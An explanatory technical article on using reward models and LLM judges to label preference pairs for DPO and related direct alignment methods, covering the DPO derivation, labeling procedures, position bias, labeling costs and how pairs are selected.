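# Reward Models as Annotators: AI-Labeled Preference Data for Direct Alignment Methods

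## Preference pairs, reward models and direct alignment

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to follow instructions from example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that, developers collect two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The prompt and its two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, form a preference pair.

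At first, people chose the better response in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the field had turned to comparisons because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. Today a model often makes the choice instead. This annotator may be a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score, or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in text. A direct alignment method then trains the policy on the labeled pairs with a classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known of these methods.

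### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a given prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this property.

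To build a reward model, developers typically take a fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

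Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy π to maximize

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is taken over responses that the policy generates. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

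This works but is awkward to run. The standard algorithm, PPO, samples new responses throughout training and keeps a reward network and a value network in memory, each perhaps as large as the policy.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues kept the RLHF objective and looked for a way to reach its solution without the reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average, over the policy's responses, of

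r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, repairs that and defines a new policy:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is π_r. This is the reference model with the probability of each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. At β = 0.1, scoring 0.1 higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7.

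Nobody can compute π_r directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels. Replacing π_r with the policy in training, and asking for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely, yields the DPO loss:

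L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)))

This is the reward-model loss with r(y) replaced by β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). That quantity is the policy's implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the policy later makes the chosen response three times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one half as likely. With β = 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is then 0.18 and the loss has fallen only to 0.61, so the gradient is still large. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

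For each pair, the loss uses the two models' probabilities and a single bit indicating which response won. It does not use information about who decided or how sure they were. A reward model can therefore supply the bit as easily as a person can, but what the policy learns from a wrong bit is a separate question.

Two closely related methods change the shape of the loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO, which replaces the logistic function with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed value, 1/(2β). *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of SLiC that uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)), which is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a margin δ. It also adds an ordinary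 fine-tuning term in place of the reference model.

IPO addresses a problem that applies to any dataset with one label per pair. If one response always wins, Bradley-Terry can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the KL penalty then stops constraining the policy, whatever the value of β. When a dataset records a single vote, a response that people would prefer 80% of the time looks like a certain winner. IPO avoids the problem by using a finite target, but *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair, whether the preference is close or obvious.

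### Where the responses come from

The derivation doesn't specify where the two responses come from. For the prompt "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue", a public dataset might hold two answers from older chatbots, with the better one marked. This pair is off-policy because the policy wrote neither answer. If the developer instead samples two answers from the policy and has them labeled, the pair is on-policy.

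A developer who collects all the pairs before training and reuses them throughout is training offline, even if the policy wrote every answer. Those answers become less typical of the policy as it changes. In online training, the developer keeps sampling new answers about the blue sky from the current policy and labeling them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an online form of DPO in which an AI annotator labels two new responses at every step. Human raters probably couldn't label responses that quickly.

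The source of the responses seems to matter. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training with the IPO loss on four open datasets. Offline training used the datasets' own pairs. Online training used fresh responses labeled by a preference model trained on those same pairs, so it had no extra human information. At an equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, according to a separate "gold" preference model that stood in for human judgment. Offline training also improved when the pairs came from a model close to the starting policy. The experiments used T5 models, which were well behind the state of the art even then, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this might affect the conclusion.

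### How reward models came back

A reward model can do two jobs. In RLHF, the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's scores. A reward model can also label preference pairs before training, as a human rater would. DPO removed the need for a separate reward model during training but still required labeled pairs, and within a year or so researchers were routinely using reward models to prepare them. The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues described begins by sampling two responses from the reference model and asking people to compare them. They expected that most users would prefer to reuse public datasets, which usually means training on off-policy pairs. Anyone who wanted labels on their own policy's responses had to hire raters again or use a model to label them.

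Some direct alignment work used a reward model from the start. SLiC-HF came out in May 2023, the same month as DPO, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as the first modern direct alignment algorithm. Zhao and colleagues tested two forms of it. The "direct" form trained on existing human comparisons of other models' summaries. The "sample-rank" form drew eight summaries from the starting policy and used a ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, to compare them in a tournament. With direct training the summaries kept getting longer without reaching a stable length, while sample-rank converged. At the best checkpoints, the direct policy beat the human-written reference summaries 83% of the time and the sample-rank policy 86%. The ranking model that labeled the sample-rank pairs also judged these comparisons, which makes the small lead hard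 to trust.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for labeling with a reward model. DPO estimates the optimal policy, and statistically, the right data for that estimate are pairs drawn from that policy. The optimal policy is unavailable, but a reward model and the formula for π_r give an approximation of it. The paper's method, RSO, samples 64 responses from the starting policy and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. It stops after accepting eight, and the reward model then labels pairs of the accepted responses.

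Liu and colleagues also asked human raters to pick the best of three responses, each from a policy trained on preference pairs from a different source. The DPO results were as follows.

| Source of the training pairs | Reddit summaries | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labeled pairs | 21% | 15% |
| Starting policy's samples, labeled by the reward model | 10% | 22% |
| RSO samples, labeled by the reward model | 48% | 31% |

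RSO won on both tasks. On Reddit summaries, raters liked plain sampling with AI labels (the middle row) less than the old human pairs, although it had scored higher on all three automatic measures in the study. Fresh responses and a reward model were evidently not enough by themselves, at least on that task.

Researchers in a second line of work were motivated by cost and cared little whose responses they labeled. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (October 2023) argued that limited money, time and rater knowledge kept open preference datasets small or narrow. They gathered 63,967 prompts, collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score all 255,864 responses. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned those scores into pairs, with the top-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, and used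 them to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. The model scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama2-Chat, which was ten times larger and trained on a large amount of human feedback. Llama2-Chat scored slightly higher on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval. GPT-4, which had scored Zephyr's training data, also graded both benchmarks.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) returned to the policy's own responses, objecting that DPO usually learned from text by people or other models. They drew 16 responses per prompt from their starting policy, scored them with a reward model, and kept every pair whose reward gap passed a threshold. In a side comparison that is more informative than the main result, they trained a reward model on a set of human-labeled pairs, used it to pick the best and worst of the policy's own responses, and ran DPO on an equal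 number of these new pairs. The resulting policy beat one trained directly on the human-labeled pairs. Both policies relied on the same human judgments, so the gain probably came from applying those judgments to the policy's own text. GPT-4 was again the grader.

By May 2024, AI labeling had become routine. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed a new loss in *SimPO* and used AI labeling as part of the setup for half of their experiments. For models that could already follow instructions, they sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, PairRM, and kept the highest and the lowest. They noted briefly that this brought the data closer to on-policy. Replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model improved the results significantly.

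### What a label costs

AI labels cost less than human labels, though estimates of the gap vary. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of labeling a pair of summaries at $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert puts a human label at about $1 to over $10 and AI feedback at less than a cent.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared how well policies learn from human and synthetic preference data when the same amount is spent on each. They priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, then trained three open models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget from $100 to $1,000. Human data did better only on helpfulness at $13,000, for two of the three models, and never caught up on summarization.

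The result is strong evidence about what a small budget can buy, but weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the synthetic pipeline generated its own conversations and responses as well as the labels. The two datasets therefore differed in much more than the annotator. An LLM judge also determined the win rates, although in a check of 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

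## How a model labels responses

A preference label is a single bit, and a model can arrive at it in several ways. Most annotators score each response separately, and the higher score wins. Others compare two responses directly. To see how they differ, take the prompt about the blue sky again, and suppose the policy has produced four answers for the seven-year-old:

- A: "Sunlight has all the colors of the rainbow in it. The air bounces the blue part around the most, so blue reaches your eyes from all over the sky."
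- B: "Air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly than long ones, a process known as Rayleigh scattering."
- C: "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea."
- D: the same explanation as A, followed by three paragraphs about sunsets and the sky on Mars.

Answers A and D are accurate and simple enough for the child. B is accurate but too hard, and C is simple but false. The scores below are made up for illustration.

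### Scores from a reward model

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one response as a single text. For each token, the network computes a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the text up to that point. The vector at the end-of-response token therefore reflects the whole text, and a final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of its numbers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, describes a reward model that takes its score from this position. A scalar reward model generates no text, so each response needs only one pass through the network.

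Suppose the reward model scores the four answers, A to D, at 2.1, 0.9, −1.4 and 2.4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between these scores. D's lead of 0.3 over A gives it a 57% chance of winning a comparison, while A's lead of 3.5 over C gives A a 97% chance. An ordinary preference pair records which answer won but omits these probabilities.

The reward model's criteria are fixed in its weights. A developer who decides that answers for children should be shorter has to find new preference pairs and retrain the model. With an LLM judge, the developer can edit the instructions instead.

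### Ratings against a rubric

A rubric-based LLM judge receives the prompt and one response, along with instructions that specify the criteria, the rating scale and the output format. The judge generates text, and a short program extracts the rating from it.

In the Tulu 3 recipe, OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, with a separate prompt template for each aspect. The response's score is the average. Four answers therefore need 16 ratings, which might come out like this:

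| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |

Averaging makes ties less common, since four ratings can produce 17 averages, while a single rating can take only five values. It also lets high ratings on some aspects make up for a low rating on another. An answer with top marks on three aspects and a 1 for truthfulness would average 4.0 and beat B, which contains no errors.

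Developers differ on whether the judge should explain its rating. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) ask for a brief justification followed by a number. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask for the numbers alone, which takes far fewer tokens. A language model generates text from left to right, so a justification can affect the rating only if it comes first.

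### Comparing two responses

A comparison prompt contains both responses, marked by position, and asks which is better. If the judge answers without written reasoning, its output can be a single token, "1" or "2". A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can see how close the decision was.

A judge that reasons in writing before giving its verdict can reach different verdicts on repeated runs, so the developer can take a majority vote. Banerjee and colleagues labeled each of their synthetic pairs by majority vote over 32 runs of Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model, with the two responses in random order. On average, 92% of the votes matched the majority on helpfulness pairs and 88% on summarization pairs. This shows that the labels were stable, but the judge could still have made the same mistake consistently.

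Comparing responses in pairs takes many more judgments as the number of responses grows. Four responses form six pairs, or 12 judgments if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Eight responses need 56 judgments, compared with eight if each response is scored separately. *TaP* (2025) presents an automated system for generating preference data that makes these extra comparisons to get more precise labels. Several language models compare each pair in both orders, and the system combines their scores into an overall score for each response. Direct verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen when each response has a single score.

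Suppose the judge is consistent on five of the six pairs of blue-sky answers, but picks whichever answer comes first when comparing A and D.

### The policy's own implicit reward

The policy can also act as the annotator without writing any judgment. After some DPO training, every response has an implicit reward equal to β times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the model from before preference training. The developer computes this reward by running the response through both models.

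Suppose the log-probability of answer A is −62 under the policy and −66 under the initial model. With β = 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.4. For answer C, the log-probabilities are −20 and −18, so its reward is −0.2. A is therefore labeled as preferred, even though C is much more probable, largely because it is short. The label depends on how much preference training raised or lowered each response's probability. Changing β changes the size of the gap between the rewards but not which response is preferred.

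Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used this reward to expand a small set of labeled pairs. They ran DPO on 2,000 labeled pairs, then sampled two responses from the resulting policy for each of 8,000 new prompts and marked the one with the higher implicit reward as chosen. They trained on these new pairs and repeated the process with 20,000 and then 30,000 prompts. They describe the original labels as human, but the pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the scores.

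The seed set, or some earlier preference training, is essential because without it the policy and the initial model are identical, and every response scores zero. The later labels apply what the policy learned from the seed set, including any mistakes, to new prompts without adding outside judgment.

Kim and colleagues tried to limit the damage by looking for doubtful labels during training. Applying σ to the gap between two implicit rewards gives a level of confidence in the label. For the least confident pairs, they softened the label, so that the loss treated the recorded winner as probably better instead of certainly better. They measured this confidence with an exaggerated version of the policy, whose next-token scores, or logits, are

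(1 + λ) · (policy's logits) − λ · (reference model's logits)

This extrapolates the change that training has made so far. It adds almost no compute because DPO already computes both sets of logits, but the check derives from the same policy, so it is hardly independent.

The resulting model did better on two chat benchmarks than models trained in the same loop with labels from an LLM judge or from PairRM, the small ranking model used in *SimPO*. The comparison gave the new method a slight advantage, because only it softened doubtful labels. DICE, which Chen and colleagues developed at about the same time, also labels with the implicit reward and focuses on controlling response length.

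### The four answers side by side

Completing the example with implicit rewards for B and D gives this table:

| Answer | Reward model | Rubric average | Comparisons won (both orders) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 4.75 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1.4 | 2.25 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | 2.4 | 4.25 | 2 | 0.7 |

The choice of annotator matters more for some pairs than for others. All four annotators rank C last, so they all give the same label to a pair of A and C. But they differ on the best answer, since the reward model and the implicit reward rank D first, the rubric ranks A first, and the comparisons tie A and D.

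### Swapping the order

LLM judges tend to favor the response in a particular position, so developers often run each comparison twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the same response both times, they keep the label. If it picks the same position both times, as it did for A and D, they drop the pair or count it as a tie.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, a November 2026 study of the stilted style of AI-written Chinese, had a policy write eight essays for each of 32 prompts. GLM-5.3-Flash then judged 382 pairs of these essays in two separate runs, with the essays in opposite orders. The runs agreed on 307 pairs, so 80% would survive if only pairs with matching judgments were kept. The study is very small, with one author, one judge model, one kind of essay and a policy of only 0.6 billion parameters. The yield could be quite different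 with another judge or with responses that differ more in quality.

Agreement between the two orders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that picks at random agrees with itself half the time. If random picks caused all 75 disagreements in Qian's data, they would also have caused about 75 of the agreements, or roughly a quarter of the labels kept. If the judge chose the first essay whenever the two were close, swapping the order would have detected every such case. Swapping can't detect a preference that is the same in both orders, such as one for shorter text.

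Filtering by agreement seems to remove worse labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, kept pairs when three LLM verdicts agreed and discarded them when the verdicts split 2–1. Four people then judged 50 pairs of each kind. Where they reached a consensus, the LLM label matched it for 77% of the kept pairs and 58% of the discarded ones. With at most 50 pairs in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

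### Ties and failed answers

Whole-number ratings produce many ties. Cheng and colleagues generated responses to the same prompts under two different instructions, and 26% of the rating comparisons for their smaller model were tied. Ties are rarer with repeated votes. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the 32 votes split evenly on fewer than 1% of pairs, which they discarded. In LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues chose at random among the responses tied for the best or worst score, so they could keep the prompt without assuming that one of the tied responses was better.

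A judge can also return an answer that the program can't read. The usual protection is to require a strict output format, such as a rating in double square brackets or a fixed set of named fields. Cheng and colleagues used named fields, set the sampling temperature to zero to make the judge's answers as consistent as possible, and excluded failed judgments. Only two of the 60,850 prompts, each with four responses, had no scored response.

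### Current recipes

*Tulu 3* adapted its procedure from UltraFeedback and likewise used four responses per prompt from a pool of models. Its developers also added pairs in which one response came from their own fine-tuned model. Before choosing a judge, they tested five candidates on the same 10,000 prompts and responses. The policies trained on the resulting labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across a set of benchmarks. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the others, and the developers chose it for its convenience, price and speed.

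Two recipes from autumn 2026 keep the outline of this procedure but take all four responses from the model they are about to train.

LLM-jp-4, from October, is a family of Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Its judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The project builds training data only with models under open-source licenses, which ruled out Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models. gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the reasoning and answers in the fine-tuning data, so it was rating models trained to imitate it.

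Under the helpfulness prompt, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. LLM-jp-4 models write out their reasoning before they answer, at one of three levels of effort, and the judge receives both the reasoning and the answer. The judge must not lower the rating because the reasoning is short. It should use the reasoning only to look for errors, contradictions and invented claims, and should lower the rating for repetition.

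For safety-related requests, the model uses a different prompt, which lists 12 kinds of risk, from hate speech to incorrect medical advice, and sets a rating scale from 1 to 5. An answer with any safety violation should get a 1 or 2, however useful the rest of it is. A safe but useless answer gets a 3. Keeping the two prompts separate makes sense because a thorough answer to a dangerous request would score high on a rubric that rewards depth and specificity.

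After filtering by score and length, the developers had 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Only about 1,200 and 1,300 of these, respectively, came from the safety prompts.

CantoneseLLM v2, from September, used labels to repair a fault left by fine-tuning, which had made the smaller of its two models skip its written reasoning in 64.5% of responses. Cheng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rate each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness of the reasoning, completeness of the answer, use of natural Cantonese in the reasoning, and overall quality. A response with no reasoning gets a 1 on both reasoning criteria. The final score combines three of these ratings with a language classifier's output and the lengths of the reasoning and answer. The trained models often ignored an instruction to reply with a single letter, which Cheng and colleagues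 later traced to having favored longer answers.

The developers lacked the resources to collect human preference labels, so the quality ratings came only from Gemini. They sampled two of the four responses with an added instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting these to be better, but Gemini rated them lower on average for both models. For the smaller model, the response without the instruction won on 54% of prompts and the detailed one on 20%. If the developers had labeled the detailed responses as better without having them rated, many of the labels would have disagreed with Gemini's ratings.

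The judging prompt left out the system message, where the added instruction appeared, so that Gemini could not identify which responses came from that instruction. But about one prompt in seven had its own task instructions in the system message, and Gemini rated responses to those prompts without the task instructions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe how the Chinese video platform Bilibili produced more than 100,000 preference pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model, using different annotators for different tasks. For open-ended writing, the developers sampled responses from their models and scored them with a reward model trained in-house. For instructions with explicit constraints, such as a length limit, people built and labeled the pairs. The report appeared in July 2026 but compares the model only with others from 2023 and 2024, so the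 method is probably older than the publication date suggests.

Li and colleagues labeled safety data without an annotator, marking a refusal as chosen and the model's ordinary response as rejected. They first tried refusals written by people, but the model assigned these a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. They then had the model write the refusals itself under a special instruction, and report that this avoided both problems.

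*Tulu 3* also labels some pairs by construction. Its developers took prompts with several constraints, each paired with a response that met them, and had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one constraint. A response to the easier prompt became the rejected response to the original. This produced nearly 20,000 pairs without any ratings. Such labels are as reliable as the rule behind them, and the Cantonese experiment showed that a sensible-looking rule can be wrong.

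### The price of labels

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o's ratings for Tulu 3 cost roughly $10,000 for about 271,000 prompts. That is 3.7 cents per prompt, or closer to 4 cents excluding the pairs that needed no ratings. Most prompts received 16 ratings.

An open-weight judge can be cheaper, even with 32 votes per pair. Banerjee and colleagues paid about $1,050 to judge 105,882 helpfulness pairs, or about one cent per pair, and $16 to generate the conversations and responses. Most of the judging cost came from repetition, since a single vote, in which the judge wrote almost 400 tokens on average, cost about 0.03 cents.

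Estimates of the price of human labeling vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by people and models together, estimates 10 to 70 cents per human-labeled pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Some of the annotators were authors working without pay, which may have lowered the estimate. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a general figure of 50 cents to $1 per human-annotated example, compared with 0.1 to 1 cent for a language model.

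Banerjee and colleagues' figure of $1.30 comes from dividing at least $60,000 in crowdworker costs by the size of a 2022 dataset. People in that project held whole conversations with a chatbot, so the figure probably covers more work than choosing between two answers.

The table applies each price to 271,000 labels, about the number in the smaller Tulu 3 model's dataset.

| Annotator | Price per label | Cost of 271,000 labels |
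|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judge, 32 votes (Banerjee and colleagues) | 1 cent | $2,700 |
| GPT-4o, ratings on four aspects (Geng and colleagues) | 3.7 cents | $10,000 |
| People (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | $0.10–$0.70 | $27,000–$190,000 |
| People (*Balancing the Budget*) | $0.50–$1.00 | $136,000–$271,000 |
| People (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $352,000 |

The units differ slightly, since GPT-4o rated four responses for most prompts and a human label usually covers two. Even so, the lowest human estimate is nearly three times the cost of the GPT-4o ratings. Time may be as big an obstacle as cost. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 271,000 labels would take about two years.

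Geng and colleagues cite the $10,000 figure to argue that developers can avoid even this expense. They matched Tulu 3's benchmark average without an annotator by always marking a small model's response as better than an even smaller model's.

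## Turning scores into training pairs

Eight scored responses to a prompt can form 28 preference pairs. The developer's choice of which pairs to keep can greatly change the trained policy, even with the same responses and scores.

### Best against worst

The usual procedure, taken from *SimPO*, is to sample n responses from the policy, score them, pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, and discard the rest. Meng and colleagues used n = 5.

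Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses widens the gap between them. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two random responses differ by about 1.1σ on average, while the best and worst of five differ by about 2.3σ. With a wider gap, the annotator is less likely to have ranked the two in the wrong order. The chosen response also scores higher than the policy's typical response.

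Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested up to 200 responses per prompt in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and found that, contrary to this reasoning, sampling more responses does not keep improving the data. They trained two Llama 3 and two Mistral models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from UltraFeedback and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares the policy's answers to 805 questions with another model's. The length-corrected win rates below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the team also tested with 400 responses per prompt.

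| Responses per prompt | Win rate, best against worst |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 23.75% |
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

Most of the benefit came from the first five responses, and the policy did worse with 60 responses than with 5. Results for the other three models also fluctuated or eventually declined. The training loss still reached lower values as n grew, because the policy was getting better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones without writing better answers.

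### A less extreme rejected response

To find out which pairs work better, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These form 21 pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always the chosen one. They built a separate dataset for each pairing and trained four models on each dataset, which gave them 84 policies.

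Pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 43.11% for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the same 200 responses. Pairs with a narrow margin did much worse. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.63%, although the chosen responses were the same. All 84 policies did at least as well as their starting models.

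The rejected response is easier to study in the run with 400 responses per prompt. In each row below, the chosen response is the highest-scoring of the 400.

| Score of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize μ − 2σ, but anything from there up to the mean works about equally well. With 805 questions, chance can move a win rate by a point or two. There is good evidence that developers should avoid the very worst response and leave a clear gap, but much weaker evidence that μ − 2σ is better than other points in that range.

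They also tried using responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ as the rejected ones, which worked little better than using the lowest-scoring response. This test is less informative than it seems, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.7σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 4σ would usually be the lowest-scoring one anyway.

The paper uses extreme value theory to explain why the worst response makes a poor training example. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and a very wide gap leaves the loss nearly flat, so the policy learns little from the pair. However, the DPO loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not the annotator's scores, so the explanation also assumes that pairs far apart in score are easy for the policy to separate. The low training loss on these pairs supports that assumption.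 Another, simpler reason may be that the worst of 200 responses is a kind of failure the policy produces about once in 200 attempts, so making it rarer does little for ordinary answers.

Few developers can generate 200 responses for every prompt just to estimate a distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random responses and choosing the highest-scoring of all n. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed scores it averages about 1.2σ below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ, but the table suggests that this hardly matters. It is more important that the worst of 200 responses has only a 1 in 40 chance of being among the five. With this rule, win rates kept rising up to 200 responses for three of the models and up to 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

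The extra sampling gives only a modest gain. With 400 responses per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.2% in the team's own five-response run and 48.2% in the *SimPO* paper's. AlpacaEval 2 is also judged by a model. On four tests with fixed answers, covering science questions, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic, going from 5 to 200 responses changed no score by more than a point. The policy may be writing better answers, or it may be moving toward preferences that the reward model and the judge share.

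### Chosen quality or the gap

Moving the chosen response up the ranking makes it better and also widens its lead over the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet undergone preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses from various sources, and a reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The starting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. After training on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were as follows.

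| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by up to 10.7. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues swapped only the rejected responses. Widening the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset raised it by 0.8. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised it by 7 to 9 points.

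Their theory points the same way. Let π⁺(y) be the probability of a response among the chosen ones and π⁻(y) its probability among the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y) · (π⁺(y) / π⁻(y))^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_ref and π⁻ cancel, leaving π⁺, the distribution of chosen responses. The policy then learns to reproduce the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of those responses limits how good the policy can become.

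But developers commonly set β near 0.1, as this team did, which makes the exponent 10. A response twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones is then upweighted by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. With an exponent this large, the policy can exaggerate whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, well beyond the level found in the chosen responses.

Geng and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response on average. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1.

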